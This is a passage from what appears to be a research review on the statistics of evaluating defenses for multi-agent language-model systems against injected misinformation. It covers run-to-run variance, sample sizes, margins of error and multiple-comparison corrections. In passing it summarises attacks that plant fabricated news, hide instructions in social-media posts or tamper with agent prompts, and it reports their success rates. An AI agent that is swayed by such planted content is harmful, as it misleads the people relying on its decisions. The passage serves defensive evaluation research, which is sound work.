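Simple instructions can have the same side effect. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph instructing agents to trust the earlier or main part of their input when a later part contradicts it. Attack success on six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%, and to zero on two of them. But if the false year arrives before the correction, an agent following this instruction would keep the false year. Tests of this defense against misinformation should therefore include true corrections as well as false additions.

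In the competition that Jain and colleagues organized, defended agents usually still gave helpful answers to harmless questions. The median team passed 96.6% of the time on the first attempt, as judged by a language model. These questions came from different scenarios than the attacks in the final rounds, so the figure doesn't show how often the defenses blocked legitimate messages in the attack scenarios.

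Many defenses can reduce missed attacks by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. STAR, for instance, gives each agent a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold would flag more attackers but also more honest agents. The ranking of two defenses could therefore depend on the thresholds their designers chose. A fairer comparison would set each defense to the same false-alarm rate on runs without injected misinformation and then measure how many false claims it stops.

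## How many runs a comparison of defenses needs

Two defenses set to the same false-alarm rate can get different scores by chance. The models may answer the same prompt differently from run to run, and the tasks or the false claims may happen to suit one of the defenses. To rank defenses, experimenters need to know how large these chance differences are and how many tasks and runs it takes to distinguish them from real ones.

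### Ten passes through the same 500 tasks

Some of the most detailed measurements come from single coding agents with no injected misinformation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. They tested each model with two scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools) and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

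A pass is one run on every task. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2–6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten passes, depending on the combination. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical pass lies from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

The gap between the best and worst passes overstates the variation between passes a little, because it grows with the number of passes. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two passes of the same agent would differ by about 1.7 points on average, and by more than 4.2 points one time in twenty. A defense that seems to gain three points in a single pass may therefore have no effect.

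Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the results more consistent. The standard deviations were 1.0–1.8 points, and clearly above 1.5 in three of the six combinations. Rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change occasional words. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens and then chose different words. One run searched a single file and failed, while the other searched the whole directory and succeeded. Changing the temperature can also change the system under test. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero.

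With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs, and 15.5% in all five. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) calls the last two measures any-run and every-run accuracy. Because an attacker may get several attempts, experimenters should report both a defense's average success rate and how often it stopped the claim in every run.

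### Repeated attacks on groups of agents

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides similar data for multi-agent systems under attack. The agents read prices, news and social media and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold an asset. Some attacks plant fabricated news, while others hide instructions in posts or tamper with an agent's prompt. The researchers ran 31 conditions three times each at temperature zero, using the same 50 combinations of asset and date. Between repetitions of the same condition, the attack success rate had a pooled standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points, and one pair of repetitions in ten differed by more than 11 points.

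This looks much noisier than the coding results, but each rate came from only 27–50 cases. Run-to-run variation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks:

standard deviation on n tasks ≈ standard deviation on 500 tasks × √(500 ÷ n)

By this formula, the coding agents' 1.5 points would become 2.6 points on 164 tasks, 4.7 on 50 and 5.3 on 40. The trading systems were therefore about as noisy as we would expect from such a small test, and we see no sign in these data that an attack makes a group less predictable. The comparison is rough because several attacks almost never succeeded, and a success rate near zero can't vary much.

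In *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026), language models tried to manipulate other agents in conversation. The standard deviation over three repeats ranged from 0 to 11.5 points. The published averages are consistent with only six or ten tasks per condition, in which case one task could move the rate by 10 points or more.

*CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a multi-agent system for diagnosing rare diseases. In one experiment, the researchers removed one agent at a time and reran 624 cases. These agents act only after the system has ranked the possible diagnoses, so removing them can't affect the ranking. Even so, the share of cases with the right disease in first place changed by 1–2.5 points. A useless defense might appear to have a similar effect. Experimenters who test defenses could estimate this variation by comparing two sets of undefended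 runs as if one of them had a defense.

### Variation between tasks, runs and claims

Scores vary because tasks differ in difficulty, because runs of the same task differ, and because some false claims are more convincing than others. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) separates the contributions of tasks and runs:

ICC = variance between tasks ÷ (variance between tasks + variance between runs of the same task)

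The ICC is 1 if every task always succeeds or always fails, in which case repeating a run adds nothing, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard, in which case all the variation comes from luck. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave agents the same questions 64 times and found an ICC of 0.50–0.74 on FRAMES, where agents combine facts from several documents, and 0.30–0.77 on GAIA, which tests assistants that use tools.

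The coding results imply an ICC of about 0.5, which is in the same range. DeepSWE-preview's average of 34.4% gives a total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.226 per run. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks gives a variance of 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.113 between runs of the same task, about half the total. In a related comparison of single agents on scientific tasks, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) found that about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same setup and the rest from changing it.

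Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. This seems wrong, because the ICC depends on how much the tasks differ as well as on how consistent the agent is. On the hardest GAIA questions, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 raised the ICC from 0.30 to 0.63, which they read as greater consistency. But their figures imply that the variance between runs roughly doubled, from about 0.04 to 0.09. The ICC rose because the variance between tasks grew even faster, from 0.02 to 0.16. An excellent agent that solved every task 95% of the time would have an ICC of zero, because its success rate would not vary between tasks.

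Run-to-run variation can also look like damage from an injection. Some tasks that succeed in one clean pass will fail in the next, even though nobody has injected anything:

expected clean-conditional loss with no injection = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − ICC)

With 75% accuracy and an ICC of 0.6, the clean-conditional loss between two clean passes is 10%. A study that uses this measure should therefore run the clean system at least twice and report the loss between the two passes. The same applies to Na and colleagues, who count an attack as successful if the decision differs from the clean one and matches the attacker's target. Their repetitions reused the original clean decisions, so they don't show how often a decision changes without an attack.

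Attack success can vary with the false claim injected, and repeating runs with one claim cannot reveal that variation. Xie and colleagues, for example, traced a single outdated notice through six frameworks, and a different notice might have spread less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attacks succeed half the time on average, that the true success rate varies between claims with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that an experiment has 60 runs. The standard error (the standard deviation of the estimated rate) would be 21 points with one claim used 60 times, 9 points with ten claims used six times each, and 6 points with 60 claims used once each.

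Sixty rewordings of one claim wouldn't count as 60 claims. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the same problem for reworded questions by resampling each question together with all its rewordings. Becker and colleagues used many claims, but a different one for each question, so a large loss could mean either that the question was hard or that the passage was convincing. Separating these explanations would take several distinct claims per question.

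A language-model judge also adds noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), judging the same recorded runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.95 points for two models, nearly as large as those from rerunning the agents.

### Margins of error and numbers of tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts standard statistical formulas to tests of language models. If a system has accuracy p on n independent tasks, with one run each, then:

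95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For test sets the size of Huang and colleagues', the margin is about ±6.6 points on 164 programming problems at 75% accuracy, and ±14 points on 50 arithmetic questions at 50%. These margins include chance variation in both the choice of tasks and the runs, so they apply when the score is used to estimate performance on other tasks of the same kind. Someone interested only in those 164 problems could use the run-to-run variation alone, which would give a margin of about ±5 points if it resembled the coding agents'.

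Comparing two conditions takes more tasks. Suppose an injection lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. If the two conditions use different tasks, then:

tasks per condition ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,250

Most of the experiments on injected misinformation used fewer than 200 tasks per test. Running both conditions on the same tasks helps because a hard task lowers both scores and so partly cancels out. If the scores in the two conditions have a correlation of r across tasks, then:

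variance of the difference = variance A + variance B − 2r × √(variance A × variance B)

With r = 0.5, the number of tasks needed falls to about 625. Of these, about 79 would go from right to wrong under the injection and 47 from wrong to right, and the difference is the five-point fall. Studies should publish both counts, because readers can't do a paired analysis with averages alone. Becker and colleagues compared their debates and votes question by question.

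If the experimenter can't find 625 tasks, repeating runs is the next best option. For a fixed number of runs, new tasks help more than repeats:

variance of the average = variance between tasks ÷ n + variance between runs ÷ (n × runs per task)

In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, spreading 400 runs over 100 tasks instead of 10 lowers the standard error by 68%. Once every available task is in use, only repeated runs can improve precision. In a paired example from Miller with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

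Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting an improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine passes per agent if the improvement is two points, and 36 if it is one point. They assume a standard deviation of 1.5 points and treat the 500 tasks as fixed. Nine passes would therefore show whether a two-point improvement is real on these tasks, but not whether it would carry over to others.

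### Five agents are not five observations

Repeated runs of one task can't replace runs on different tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues collected 3,200 answers from GPT-4o with web search on FRAMES, 64 for each of 50 questions. If all 3,200 answers were independent, the margin of error on the 63.5% accuracy would be ±1.7 points. The published margin is ±11.8 points because it accounts for there being only 50 questions.

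Agents in a group pose the same problem because their errors tend to coincide, as they did in the long debates described earlier. If r is now the correlation between agents in the same run, then:

effective number of agents = runs × agents per run ÷ (1 + (agents per run − 1) × r)

If 100 runs have five agents each and the correlation between agents in the same run is 0.8, the effective sample size is 500 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 119. If the attack success rate per agent were 50%, the margin of error would be ±9.0 points. Treating the 500 agents as independent would understate it as ±4.4 points.

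The simplest remedy is to calculate one number per run, such as the share of agents that adopted the claim, and use those numbers to calculate the margin of error. Repeated runs of the same task still need to be grouped, which is why Zhou and colleagues resampled whole tasks in their study of message faults. Accounting for grouping can make a large difference. Miller found that it tripled the standard error on one reading test whose questions share passages.

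### Recovered loss when the drop is small

Recovered loss depends on three noisy scores (clean, attacked and defended), and dividing by a small drop from clean to attacked magnifies the noise. The next table shows how recovered loss changes, for a large drop and a small one, when one of the three scores changes by four tasks out of 164. Four tasks is about one standard deviation if these systems vary as much as the coding agents did. The large drop uses the scores behind Huang and colleagues' 96.4% (125, 71 and 123 tasks solved), and the small drop uses invented scores (123, 115 and 120).

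| Recovered loss | Large drop | Small drop |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 96% | 63% |
| Clean score four tasks higher | 90% | 42% |
| Clean score four tasks lower | 104% | 125% |
| Attacked score four tasks higher | 96% | 25% |
| Attacked score four tasks lower | 97% | 75% |
| Defended score four tasks higher | 104% | 113% |
| Defended score four tasks lower | 89% | 13% |

With the small drop, the same defense could look nearly useless or better than perfect. If the clean score were eight tasks lower, the drop would be zero and the ratio undefined.

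Even with the large drop, the margin is wide once it also covers the choice of tasks. For the 96.4% recovery, the margin is about ±28 percentage points if the scores are independent, or ±20 if they correlate at 0.5 across tasks. The defenses clearly recovered most of the loss, but the exact share is uncertain. Studies should report the gain in percentage points with its margin, and add the share of the loss recovered only when the drop is several times larger than its own margin.

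However, a large drop doesn't guarantee a meaningful ratio. Wiedmann and colleagues use a similar ratio, the share of the gap between a plain model and a specialist program that an agent closes. On one task, estimating the distance of galaxies from images, the plain model did so badly that giving the average value for every galaxy would have closed 78% of the gap, more than the 75% the agents closed on average. Misinformation can create the same problem on two-option questions, where misled groups may score well below chance. If a group scored 90% when clean and 30% under injection, a defense that made it guess at random would be credited with recovering a third of the loss.

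### Chance winners

The more defenses an experiment compares, the more likely it is that the top scorer wins by luck. Suppose seven defenses all have a true accuracy of 70%, and an experimenter tests each one once on the same 164 tasks, with a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. On average, the highest score would be about 3.4 points above the true accuracy and 6.8 points above the lowest score. If the experiment were repeated, the winner would probably score lower and might well not win again.

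Significance tests need a correction when a study compares many defenses. Seven defenses form 21 pairs, so testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about one false finding on average even if all the defenses were equally good. To guard against this, Holm's method orders the pairs from smallest to largest p-value (the chance of a difference at least this large if there is no real one). With 21 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.0024, the next below 0.05 ÷ 20, and so on until a pair misses its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among all findings.

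*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies these corrections to every pair, even those a user might prefer to leave out. But no correction can account for the prompts and thresholds that developers tried and discarded before the published test. A more reliable approach is to choose the best defense on one set of tasks and claims, then measure it on another.

### Large effects and small rankings

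One run per task can be enough when the effect is large. The margins below come from applying the formulas to results from earlier sections, assuming one run per task and, for *INFA-GUARD*, about 60 tasks per test.

| Comparison | Tasks | Difference in points | 95% margin, independent | 95% margin, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: both defenses against none | 164 | 31.7 | ±10.1 | ±7.2 |
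| Huang and colleagues: both defenses against the Inspector alone | 164 | 0.6 | ±9.4 | ±6.7 |
| Luo and colleagues: BlindGuard against G-Safeguard (GPT-5-Nano, CSQA, independent attackers) | 400 | 12.5 | ±6.7 | ±4.8 |
| *INFA-GUARD*: majority vote on GSM8K without and with the Challenger | 60 | 10.0 | ±15.0 | ±10.7 |
| *INFA-GUARD*: G-Safeguard against AgentSafe on tool attacks | 60 | 0.4 | ±11.4 | ±8.1 |

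The two defenses of Huang and colleagues clearly do better than no defense, and BlindGuard's lead in that test is also larger than its margin of error. In the fourth row, the Challenger appears to harm majority votes, but the difference is about six tasks and could be chance.

Na and colleagues similarly distinguish large differences from small ones in their data. An attack on the agent that makes the final decision succeeded on 95.5–98.9% of the days when the clean decision differed from the attacker's target, compared with 13.8–53.3% for the other attacks, and it ranked first in all three repetitions. Na and colleagues describe differences of a few points as only indicative.

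An extreme percentage can come from very few trials. In one test, an attack on the trading agent succeeded 100% of the time with Microsoft shares, but it could have succeeded on only three days. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 29% to 100%.
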